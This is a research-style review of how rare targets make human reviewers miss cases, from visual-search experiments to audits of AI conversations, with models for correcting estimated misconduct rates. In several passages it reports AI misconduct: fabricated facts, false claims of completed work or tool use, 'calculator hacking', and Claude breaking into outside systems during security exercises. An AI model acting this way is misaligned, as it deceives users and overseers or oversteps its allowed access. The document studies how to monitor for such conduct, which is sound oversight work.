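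The timing of the answers supports this. In the group without corrections, answers before a miss were on average 231 milliseconds faster than answers before a hit. After a miss, people slowed by 161 milliseconds even though nobody had told them they were wrong, so they had probably noticed some of their mistakes.

In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting people correct themselves made the effect of prevalence on the error rate smaller. They concluded that it removed the effect, but their data don't establish that. Misses still rose from 4% to 10%, and although the rise was not statistically significant, an experiment with ten people in the group could easily fail to confirm a real one.

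Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. People did a harder task, searching baggage images, and could correct their answers, but the prevalence effect persisted. Wolfe's laboratory had also given people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, and miss rates remained fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected that watching the clock is a distraction, that people may have waited before starting to search, and that the delay may have been too short to break the habit. These objections don't explain why people still missed targets when they could correct their answers.

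The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the tasks differed in difficulty. A tool in an uncluttered display is easy to recognise, so a large share of the few remaining misses will be slips of the finger. In an image full of overlapping objects, people more often fail to find or recognise the target, and a second chance to press a key does not help. Slips may also explain more misses in some real jobs than in others. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that slips explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and read fewer than 100 a day. They thought slips more plausible at airports, where inspection takes three to five seconds.

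### Searching a display that never ends

If people missed rare targets mainly because they gave up early, rarity should matter less when there is no separate display to give up on. Becker and colleagues tested this in 2024. Their online participants watched Ts, Ls or similar shapes drift across the screen for 24 minutes, with 24 items in view at any time, and pressed a key only when they saw a target. Other participants searched still displays of the same shapes.

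The effect of rarity was not detectably smaller in moving displays than in still ones. Across both kinds, people detected 48% of targets when 40% of the displays (or six-second stretches of the moving one) held one, and 44% when 10% did. In a second experiment, people looked for both a T and an L, one of which was four times as common as the other. Half of the displays held a target throughout the experiment, so people had no reason to give up sooner on one letter than on the other. They still found the common letter more often, detecting 41% of its appearances and 37% of the rare letter's.

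Becker and colleagues explain both results with an activation threshold, which is how much an item must stand out or resemble the target before a person attends to it. If rarity raises this threshold, people quit still displays early because they inspect fewer items, and in moving displays they let more items drift past without attending to them. Becker and colleagues think rarity also makes people stricter in judging the items they do attend to.

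The experiments are strong evidence that early quitting is not the only cause, but weaker evidence that it contributes little. The prevalence effect was only about five percentage points, and each group's average in the first experiment was uncertain by about two points either way, so that experiment could not reliably distinguish a full-sized effect in moving displays from one half as large. The researchers also did not track participants' eyes, and they acknowledge that some people may have "quit" by looking away from the screen.

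### What could carry over to reading

All of these experiments used images, so applying their results to text is an inference. Of the explanations for misses, a stricter criterion depends least on vision, because the formula applies to any judgement based on uncertain evidence. A reviewer who has cleared 300 conversations in a row can come to require more proof before calling an odd reply deceptive. The inconvenience of a false alarm, such as writing up a case that a colleague then dismisses, could make the criterion stricter still.

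Reviewers seem at least as likely to quit early with text as with pictures, because a long conversation has many places to stop and is easy to skim. The experiments with inserted targets suggest that a reviewer who usually finds misconduct in the first few exchanges may learn to stop there.

Guidance would have to work differently in audits, because a reviewer who reads every line in order needs nothing to draw their gaze. Reviewers who skim or search for keywords do rely on guidance. They will look most closely at passages that resemble misconduct they have seen before, and may miss kinds they have rarely or never seen. A reviewer who reaches the right line must still recognise the deception. A false claim to have run a test looks the same on the page as a true one, so the reviewer may have to check the action log.

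Slips of the finger are plausible when reviewers clear a short item every few seconds with a single key, but unlikely when each item takes minutes. *Effortful responses change quitting strategies in visual search* reports that people missed fewer targets, and took longer over displays with no target, when they had to press three keys to answer "absent" and one to answer "present". Review software could likewise require several keypresses to clear an item. It could also include a button to reopen the previous item, giving reviewers the second chance that Fleck and Mitroff's participants had.

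The moving displays resemble watching an AI agent's actions scroll by as they happen. Wolfe similarly distinguishes screening, where an image stays until the reader moves on, from older vigilance experiments, where the signal is brief. In vigilance tasks, detection also tends to fall as the shift goes on (the vigilance decrement). By contrast, a saved conversation stays on the screen, so a reviewer who misses something could have read the line again.

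## When rarity makes judges flag more

In the experiments described so far, people who search for rare targets demand more evidence and flag less. But in some tasks, as clear examples of a category disappear, people start to flag items they would earlier have cleared. Psychologists call this widening of the category prevalence-induced concept change. Auditors need to know which shift to expect, because they could miss real cases if they demand more evidence, or flag doubtful ones if their category widens.

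### Dots, faces and research proposals

The effect got its name from *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), which reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the simplest, 21 students saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other group, the share from the blue half was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% and stayed there for the last 650.

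Students who kept seeing blue dots as often as before judged the last 200 dots the same way as the first 200. When blue dots became rare, students began to call some dots blue that they would have rejected at the start. Most of this change was in the middle of the range, where a dot could pass for either colour.

Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the shift. They warned students that blue dots would become less common, but the shift still appeared. They asked other students to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some of them a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. The request alone did not reduce the shift. With the bonus, the shift was smaller than it was without any instruction, but it did not go away. The shift also appeared when blue dots became rare all at once. When blue dots became more common, rising from 6% to 50%, students became stricter about what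 counted as blue.

The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. Once threatening faces became rare, the students began to see neutral ones as threatening.

The last experiment is the most relevant to audits, because the students read text and judged it on ethics. Each of 84 students played a member of an institutional review board, the committee that decides whether researchers may carry out a study on people. They approved or rejected 240 proposals, which averaged 25 words. Levari and colleagues had already sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, based on several hundred online raters' judgments of whether each study should go ahead. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching.

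For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, the second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often than at the start, while the first group's standard did not change.

This does not show that the later judgements were wrong. Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because there is no objectively correct answer to whether a purplish dot is blue or a proposal is acceptable. A student who rejects the itching plant late in the session may have been too lenient earlier. But an audit that compares one month with another needs the same standard in both, whether strict or lenient.

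### Telling people whether they were right

Many search experiments tell participants after each answer whether it was correct, but Levari's experiments did not. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this feedback explains why the two kinds of experiment had different results. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. In both sets, half of the first 200 dots were blue, and then, without announcement, only 10% were.

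When blue dots became rare, people called dots blue less often if they got feedback and more often if they didn't. Their d′ stayed about the same in both cases, so their criterion had moved in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues found the same reversal with 48 people who judged shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, but only among those who did the part without feedback first. People who started with feedback became strict and stayed strict after the feedback stopped.

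When blue was rare, participants who received feedback sometimes rejected even the bluest dots, which hardly anyone would call ambiguous. The feedback showed them both how rare blue dots were and where the researchers had drawn the line between blue and purple, an arbitrary point halfway along the range. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

### Why feedback might decide the direction

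Lyu and colleagues suggest that people watch different things depending on what they are told. The table shows what happens in 1,000 items if prevalence falls but the reviewer described earlier still catches 84% of targets and flags 16% of harmless items.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 500 | 228 |
| Misses | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 80 | 144 |

Without feedback, the reviewer can notice only that they are flagging less often. That could mean that targets are rarer or that the reviewer has become too strict. A reviewer who suspects they are too strict will flag more doubtful items to compensate. Returning fully to 500 flags would require a criterion of about −0.9, at which the reviewer would flag nearly half of the harmless items.

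With feedback, the reviewer learns that nine out of ten mistakes are now false alarms, and can reduce them by flagging less. To make false alarms and misses equally common, the reviewer would need a criterion of about 0.7, which would lower the hit rate from 84% to 62%. Caruso and colleagues add that when targets are rare, the most common feedback is that "nothing here" was the right answer, which strengthens the habit of giving it.

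One of Levari's results counts against this explanation. Students who had been told that blue dots would become less common had good reason to expect fewer "blue" answers and no need to doubt their own standard, but they still widened the category. Lyu and colleagues reply that people often adjust too little for a change in prevalence even when they know about it.

Levari and colleagues instead suggest that people judge each item by comparing it with others they have seen recently. A purplish dot looks bluer after a run of purple ones. This would explain why the warning failed, since people may keep making a comparison even when they know it is misleading. On this view, feedback would help by giving people a fixed standard. But that should only have stopped the category from widening, whereas Lyu's participants narrowed it. Feedback may both correct the comparison and teach people that targets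 are rare.

Other experiments suggest that what people believe about prevalence matters more than feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe an earlier study in which researchers gave no feedback but told participants how common the targets were before each set of images. Participants became stricter when targets were rare. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues studied also received no feedback in the clinic, but they knew from experience that few women who come for screening have cancer. Feedback can also make people less strict. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers falsely told participants that they had missed some targets, and the participants then flagged targets more readily and found more of the real ones.

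### Searches, road hazards, blood cells and faces

Dots and shapes appear alone, so judges don't have to search for them. In visual search, withholding feedback weakens the conservative shift but does not reliably reverse it. Caruso and colleagues compared experiments with and without trial-level feedback in a meta-analysis, using 56 comparisons from 28 publications. The shift toward a stricter criterion was 0.97 larger with feedback (b = −0.97, on the same scale as the average shift of −1.80).

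The 95% confidence interval for the effect of feedback runs from −1.86 to −0.08, so the effect could be very large or close to zero. The estimate also comes from comparing different experiments, and those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Summaries of performance at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication. If the average is about right, laboratory experiments with constant feedback overstate how large the low-prevalence effect is in jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

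Several teams have tested feedback directly. In the conference poster *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which drivers watched third-of-a-second clips of real roads and said whether they showed a hazard. (This is Benjamin Wolfe, not the Jeremy Wolfe of the baggage studies.) Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience, mostly medical technologists, to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia.

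| Task | Fall in prevalence | With trial-level feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots (Lyu and colleagues) | 50% to 10% | Stricter | More liberal |
| T among Ls (Cox) | 80% to 20% | More misses | No reliable change in misses, more false alarms |
| Road hazards (Song and Wolfe) | 50% to 4% | Stricter | Stricter, but by less than half as much |
| Blood cells (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe) | 50% to 20% | Stricter | No reliable change |

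Cox treats the extra false alarms as a sign of concept change. They are weaker evidence than the result with dots, because a more liberal criterion should also reduce misses. More false alarms with the same number of misses would mean people had become worse at telling a T from an L.

In their road experiments, Song and Wolfe measured how dangerous a clip had to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, for drivers to be as likely as not to call it a hazard. When hazards were rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 with feedback and by 0.13 without it. Caruso and colleagues summarise the study as finding a low-prevalence effect only with feedback. But the rise without feedback was also statistically significant, though it was no longer detectable when Song and Wolfe split the hazards into four groups by severity.

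Another group of drivers received feedback only when they missed a hazard. Their threshold for flagging rose by 0.23, more than for drivers who got no feedback. If people simply try to even out their mistakes, hearing only about misses should have made them flag more. Perhaps the drivers learned that hazards were rare from how seldom they heard about a miss. Each experiment had only 16 drivers, so the differences between these groups are uncertain.

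In the blood cell study, the professionals' criterion also moved less than the novices' when both groups received feedback. But the professionals' criterion was already strict, at 0.37, before they had received any feedback and when half of the images showed blast cells. The novices' was close to zero under the same conditions. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that this difference reflects training or work in places where disease is rare. Novices could acquire a similar habit in minutes. Those who began with feedback had a criterion of about 0.9 in the part without it, even though half of the cells were blast cells again at the start of that part.

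A large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, also found that people carry their criterion from one set of images to the next. Low prevalence with feedback made participants less willing to flag lesions in the following set. Without feedback, people became slightly more willing to flag lesions when they were rare, but the change was not statistically significant.

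Face matching gives the least consistent results. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked people to compare a photograph with the one on an identity card. Professionals who check identity cards accepted more fake ones when fakes were rare, just as untrained people did. In earlier, similar experiments, feedback made this effect worse. Without feedback, according to Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, one team found that people flagged mismatches more readily when they were rare, another found a small change in that direction and a third found none.

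Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suspect that the clarity of the category explains part of this variation. People agree on what a T or a gun looks like, but they draw the line around "blue" or "unethical" in different places. Faces and blood cells fall in between. Without feedback or knowledge of prevalence, concept change is strongest where the line is unclear. But no study has tested this explanation systematically, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

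### Documents judged among other documents

Experiments on document review, such as deciding which of many files are relevant to a legal case, offer evidence about longer texts. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, tested whether such decisions depend on the other documents in the pile. They placed the same documents among others selected in different ways and compared how often people judged those shared documents relevant.

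People called the test documents relevant 42% of the time when the documents around them had been selected as likely to be relevant, and 54% of the time when the surrounding documents had been selected at random or because a classifier was unsure about them. A document seemed more relevant when fewer of its neighbours were obviously relevant, just as a purplish dot seems bluer among purple ones. If a shift in the criterion caused the entire difference, that shift was at least 0.3 standard deviations.

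The result held for a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents, and under several definitions of relevance. Roegiest and Cormack conclude that researchers should be careful about treating any set of human labels as the truth, including those used to train or evaluate a classifier.

Smucker and Jethani (2010), in *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited*, had already found that people judge relevance differently depending on the precision of the search results, meaning the share that is relevant. Roegiest and Cormack report that people in that study, as in their own, were more likely to judge a document relevant when precision was low.

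These studies support concept change in text, but they do not isolate the effect of rarity. Many of the documents that puzzle a classifier may be relevant, so targets are not necessarily rare among them, and these documents are likely to be harder to judge than a random selection. The studies also compare judgments of different sets of documents, whereas Levari and colleagues tracked the same people as a category became rare and saw their standard change. Both groups in Roegiest and Cormack's study may have started with the same standard and drifted apart, or the first few documents may have set each group's standard.

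### A forged citation and a flattering reply

Two kinds of chatbot misconduct show how this could work in an audit. One is a forged citation to a paper that does not exist. The other is flattery, such as praise for a weak business plan.

A forged citation has a clear standard, because the reviewer can look up the paper. Each lookup also shows the reviewer whether the citation was forged, much as trial-level feedback would. After 200 citations that turn out to be real, the reviewer learns that forgeries are rare and may stop checking. The likely error is therefore a miss, and false alarms should be few because a search usually shows whether the paper exists.

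This prediction does not depend on a supervisor's feedback. Fleck and Mitroff's participants received none, and they still missed more tools as tools became rare. They could see for themselves that most displays contained no tool.

Reviewers can't check for flattery the way they can check a citation by looking up the paper. "This plan is flawless" is a clear case, "a strong start" may or may not be, and "good question" is ordinary politeness. Suppose a reviewer trains on examples full of blatant flattery, then moves to real conversations where it is rare. Levari's results suggest that "a strong start" will begin to look like flattery, and that a written warning will not prevent this. The reviewer's count of flattering replies could then stay level even as the chatbot flatters less.

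That prediction is less secure than the one about citations. A reviewer who knows that flattery is rare may flag less instead, as people did when researchers told them how common blood cell abnormalities were. If a senior reviewer checks every flag and dismisses most of them, the first reviewer hears about false alarms but never about misses. Lyu's explanation implies that this would also make the reviewer flag less, but none of these experiments tested feedback on false alarms alone.

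The same kind of misconduct can also include both clear and doubtful cases. A citation to a paper that does not exist is clearly bad, but when a chatbot cites a real paper, reviewers can disagree about how much the paper must support the claim. They could start counting loose paraphrases as misconduct and still fail to look up the few papers that do not exist. Flagging more doubtful passages will not necessarily catch more of the clear cases, some of which may be in passages the reviewers never read.

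## Does the effect reach reviewers of AI conversations?

How much either shift matters for a misbehavior audit depends on what its human reviewers read. In two large audits that AI companies published in 2026, AI models did nearly all the reading, and people saw only a small selection.

### What auditors read

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, estimates how often the company's models misbehave in ordinary chats. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed by software. The sample was random but excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A version of GPT-5 graded the last reply in each conversation, using a separate prompt for each kind of misconduct. The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4, which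 was released in March 2026. The last column shows how many replies a person would have to read, on average, to find one case.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases per 100,000 replies | Replies read per case |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 322.3 | 310 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 259.1 | 390 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 410 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 480 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 2,800 |
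| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 12,000 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The eight kinds of misaligned behavior the researchers tracked add up to about 1.1% of replies, or less if some replies fall into two categories. These rates count the replies the AI grader flagged, so they include its false alarms and leave out any misaligned replies it missed.

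Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet named. They aimed to rule out any that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and they found none in GPT-5.4's traffic. The bound assumes, as they state, that their procedure finds every new kind that appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. Their main support is that the procedure would have caught calculator hacking before OpenAI released the model that introduced it. They call this limited evidence because calculator hacking was fairly common. An automated pipeline did the search, so the human low-prevalence effect may not apply, but finding every kind that makes up one item in 70,000 is a lot to expect of any reviewer.

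Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched its agent logs for much rarer events, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026, identified three incidents the next day and disclosed the break-ins that month. It used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but they missed a batch. In August, staff found a fourth incident in that batch while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

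Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The four incidents took place in seven runs, or about one run for every 69 million transcripts scanned.

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own report, researchers review only about 50 agent runs a week by hand, after monitoring software and a second filter have narrowed the pool.

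People also read transcripts to check the AI graders. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested three AI judges that look for agents doing more than the user asked. One person read ten transcripts for each judge: four the judge had flagged, three it had cleared and three that were borderline. The reader saw the judge's rubric (its written definition of the behaviour) but not its verdicts, and so got no feedback from them while reading. The researchers then weighted the results to estimate how each judge would perform on the full set. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026), a study of how users abuse chatbots, one author re-read a tenth of the items that an AI judge had labelled, also without seeing the labels.

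### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting the low-prevalence effect in audits runs as follows:

1. Targets are rare among the items that reviewers read.
2. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before flagging an item, or stop searching it sooner.
3. Reading a transcript involves both searching and judging, so either change would reduce hits.
4. Therefore, reviewers miss a larger share of misconduct than they would if it were common.

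The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true of the audit. Even then, it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, because a miss rate from a search for tools or tumours is a poor guide to how many lies a reader of chat logs will overlook.

### How rare targets are for the reader

Targets are rare for someone who reads chats at random. At OpenAI's rates, a reviewer who reads 1,000 replies looking for lies about tools should encounter about two. The rate per conversation is higher. If conversations averaged ten replies, up to 2% of them would contain such a lie, and fewer if the lies cluster in the same conversations.

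The people who checked the AI judges were in a different position. A judge had already flagged at least four in ten of the transcripts that the overeagerness reader saw, so that reader probably encountered targets about as often as participants do in laboratory experiments with common targets. The low-prevalence effect therefore gives little reason to doubt that reader's hit rate. It is more of a concern for a person who reads a random sample, but both companies gave that job to AI models.

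However, targets can still be rare after filtering. Anthropic's first scan discarded about 98% of the transcripts, but the seven runs were still only about one in 1.3 million of those that remained. For the researchers who read 50 agent runs a week, targets could be either common or rare. If most of those runs are false alarms, targets remain rare despite two stages of filtering.

Some kinds of misconduct can also be rare in a set of conversations where misconduct overall is common. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner mixed common and rare tools as targets, people missed the rarest kind most often, even though targets overall were common. If the same is true of text, a reviewer who sees fabricated facts every day could still overlook an AI's false claim that it is working in the background, which is about forty times rarer.

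### Demanding more evidence or stopping sooner

Most of the evidence that rarity changes how people search comes from images. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives a reason to expect that people who check written AI work also stop sooner when errors are rare. Its model assumes that a share q of drafts contain one error each. Finding the error takes κ minutes on average, and the chance that the checker still hasn't found it shrinks exponentially with checking time. An error takes R minutes to repair if the checker catches it and leads to a loss of c minutes if the checker misses it.

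Each further minute of checking is less likely to find anything than the one before. Checking pays until the expected saving from one more minute falls below a minute, which happens after:

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

If errors are rarer than q†, checking does not pay at all. Otherwise, the chance of missing an error that is there is q†/q, so halving the prevalence doubles the miss rate. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. Those values give:

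| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 2% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 17% |
| 1% | under 1 minute | 85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% |

A checker who simply wants to use time well would therefore miss a larger share of errors when they are rarer. The share of all drafts that go out with an error is 0.85% in each of the first three rows.

The model describes what a time-saving checker should do, and people may behave differently. Its exact figures also depend on the exponential assumption. Without it, Lijo can prove only that a person who believes errors are rarer will check for no longer than someone who believes they are more common. The model also does not suit an audit that counts cases, but reviewers whose company judges them by how many conversations they get through have a reason to behave like the time-saving checker.

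The lack of feedback in audits should weaken the shift towards a stricter criterion, as it appeared to do in the visual search experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled. Vague categories could even reverse the shift, as happened when students in Levari's study judged research proposals.

Among the kinds of misconduct on OpenAI's list, calculator hacking resembles a forged citation because the log shows whether the model ran a search. The main danger is that reviewers won't check it. Concealing uncertainty is more like flattery, because the reviewer has to judge how much doubt the model should have expressed. For such vague categories, the laboratory evidence doesn't settle even which way reviewers' judgments would shift, because reviewers usually know that misconduct is rare, and that may make them stricter about what counts as misconduct.

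Either shift would be hard to detect from an audit's own records, because reviewers also disagree with the rubric when targets are not rare. The person who checked the overeagerness judges let some file edits pass as unimportant, although the rubric covered any editing, creating or deleting of files while answering. The researchers attributed this to a misinterpretation of the rubric. In the study of abuse of chatbots, the human reader and the AI judge disagreed on eight items, and the human was more liberal on six. If either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so it shows no reliable tendency.

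A written rubric can reduce such disagreements. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of AI models to grade how serious various details in medical consultations were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.18 without a rubric and 0.66 with one. The figures come from different pairs of models and different sets of details, so the rubric may not account for the whole gap. They also don't show whether a rubric keeps a person's standard steady as targets become rarer.

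### Finding the passage and judging it

Reading a transcript involves searching. The runs in which Claude broke into outside systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a reviewer of such a log will not read every line with equal care. The evidence may also be in two places, as when an agent claims in its final message that all tests passed but the failed test is far back in the log.

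A search can also fail before anyone opens a transcript. Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident because it never covered the batch that contained it. This corresponds to a target nobody looked at in a screening task, although the cause was the choice of what to search, not how anyone read the transcripts.

Reviewers can also find the right passage and still accept an innocent explanation of it, as Anthropic's handling of the first three incidents shows. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude was disregarding considerable evidence to the contrary, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Rarity can't explain the first reading, because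 Anthropic already knew which runs were the incidents.

Some misconduct is an omission, so the transcript contains no offending passage to find. A chatbot that summarises a contract and leaves out the cancellation fee has misled the user, but every sentence of its summary may be true. To notice this, the reviewer has to know what the summary should have included. Visual search has no close equivalent, since a target in an X-ray is always somewhere in the image. The kinds of error therefore probably differ between images and transcripts, even if rarity increases errors in both.

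### Evidence from people who read

Nobody appears to have directly measured how the share of targets that people miss in AI conversations changes with prevalence. The claim that the low-prevalence effect applies to reviewers of these conversations is therefore an inference from other tasks. At 1% prevalence, a direct test would require each participant to read 2,000 conversations. At four minutes each, that would take 133 hours, or more than three working weeks.

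The closest published experiment used email. In Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), participants did simulated clerical work with messages that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, the same shape that Mitroff and Biggs found among players of the airport game.

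This experiment is closer to an audit than searches for tools or letters are, because participants handled written messages one after another and could stop paying attention to any of them. But at the 1% rate only three of the 300 emails were attacks, so a single miss changes a participant's hit rate by 33 percentage points, and the average is reliable only with enough participants. Three attack rates are also too few to distinguish a logarithmic curve from other curves that bend the same way. And the rise in successful attacks could come from participants requiring more evidence before flagging an email or from reading less carefully.

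Sawyer's dissertation, Sawyer (2015), also reports that a higher share of signals led to higher accuracy in driving, cyberattack and battlefield tasks, though people found the work more demanding when signals were more frequent. Its cyberattack experiment may be the same one as in the 2018 article, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. *Cyber Vigilance*, a cyber-defence study by Sawyer, reports that performance rose with the share of signals and fell as events arrived faster. If the effect of speed carries over to reviewing AI conversations, raising reviewers' quotas would cause more misses on top of any caused by rarity.

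Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox". As automatic filters remove more attacks, the person checking the rest becomes more likely to miss those that get through. Similarly, if AI developers train misconduct out of their models, their auditors could miss a larger share of the cases that remain.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in audits than in the email study, at least for the vaguer kinds of misconduct. The study's participants had other work to do with each message, while an auditor reads only to find targets, which should help. Also, an email is either part of an attack or not, but much misconduct by chatbots is a matter of degree, and vague categories could lead auditors to flag more conversations.

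In 2025, Biro and others tested physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients, in which the researchers had planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. This suggests that having no passage to look at does not by itself make an error harder to catch for an expert who knows what the text should contain. The finding does not show whether physicians would have caught fewer errors of either kind if errors had been rarer. A reader of random chats also lacks the physicians' knowledge of what should be there, since the chats may cover subjects as different as tax law and plumbing.

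Screening abstracts for a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question, resembles an audit more closely than handling email does. Screeners may read thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen relevant studies, and they judge each abstract against written criteria. Two people often screen the same abstracts independently, so one screener's misses show up when the other catches them. A researcher could compare miss rates between reviews with many relevant abstracts and reviews with few. This comparison would share a weakness with the airport game, because relevant abstracts might also be harder to recognise in the reviews that have few of them.

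### AI models as reviewers

AI models do most of the reading in large audits, so it matters whether rarity affects them too. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested three open models, versions of LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, on long texts. As the share of harmful sentences rose, the models found a larger proportion of them. This rise in the hit rate parallels the effect in people. A larger share of the sentences they flagged was also truly harmful, but that would happen even with a constant hit rate and false alarm rate, because there were more harmful sentences to flag. These models are well behind current ones, which may do better.

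Lijo tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in October 2026. The model checked short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, by looking up lines in the companies' published accounts. The prompt said that a lookup takes 3 minutes, that a missed error wastes 10 hours, and how often the drafter made mistakes. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

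The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, but within each brief it nearly always checked either every line or none. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked no lines in three out of four briefs. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of briefs, and at 10% or more it always did.

Lijo then gave the model 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error, and told it that the rate was 3%. The model made no lookups in 29 of the briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. It missed each error because it had not looked at a line that would have exposed it. In another version, the prompt told the model to treat the stated rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 briefs, the model remarked that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

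This resembles a person who stops searching sooner after being told that targets are rare. Given the payoffs in the prompt, skipping the check at 3% was the right decision, and the mistake came from the false figure. An auditor who tells an AI reviewer that misconduct is very rare could unintentionally have the same effect.

The test does not show that a run of harmless items makes an AI reviewer careless. The model received each brief in a separate session, so it never saw one clean draft after another, and only the stated rate could influence it. The test also does not show how often the model misses rare errors, because none of the drafts at the 2% rate contained an error and only one at the 5% rate did.

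## What missed cases do to an audit's figures

An audit usually produces a figure, such as the share of conversations that contain deception, whether people or AI models do the reading. Misses lower that figure, and false alarms raise it. The hit rates and false alarm rates in the examples below are assumptions, but two of the hit rates, 93% and 70%, match what Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found when people searched for tools at 50% and 1% prevalence.

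If H is the hit rate, F the false alarm rate and p the prevalence, the share of conversations that a reader flags is:

reported rate = H × p + F × (1 − p)

The first term is the real cases the reader catches, and the second is the harmless conversations the reader flags by mistake. Solving for p gives:

p = (reported rate − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. It fails when H equals F, because the flags then carry no information about prevalence (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*).

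### A count

Suppose an auditor draws 20,000 conversations at random and 0.1% of them, or 20, contain deception. The table shows what four readers would report on average.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Real cases flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0 | 18.6 | 0 | 0.093% |
| 70% | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0.07% |
| 93% | 0.1% | 18.6 | 20 | 0.193% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 14 | 20 | 0.17% |

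A reader with a false alarm rate of 0.1% wrongly flags about 20 of the 19,980 harmless conversations, which is about as many as there are real cases. In simulations at nine levels of prevalence, *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) similarly shows that the false alarm rate limits the accuracy of an estimate when prevalence is low, and the hit rate limits it when prevalence is high.

The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out. With a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 0.03%, the reader flags 14 deceptive conversations and 6 harmless ones. The reported rate is exactly right, but only because the 6 false alarms offset the 6 deceptive conversations the reader missed.

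False alarms take much less time to remove than misses. The reader in the last row flags 34 conversations, which a colleague could recheck in a little over two hours at four minutes each. Finding the six missed cases would take more than 1,300 hours, because the colleague would have to reread the 19,966 conversations the reader cleared. Veterinary surveillance relies on the same asymmetry. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, note that analysts usually assume no false positives when an infection is rare or absent, because vets investigate every positive test. They add that this assumption may not be reasonable if nobody does confirmatory tests.

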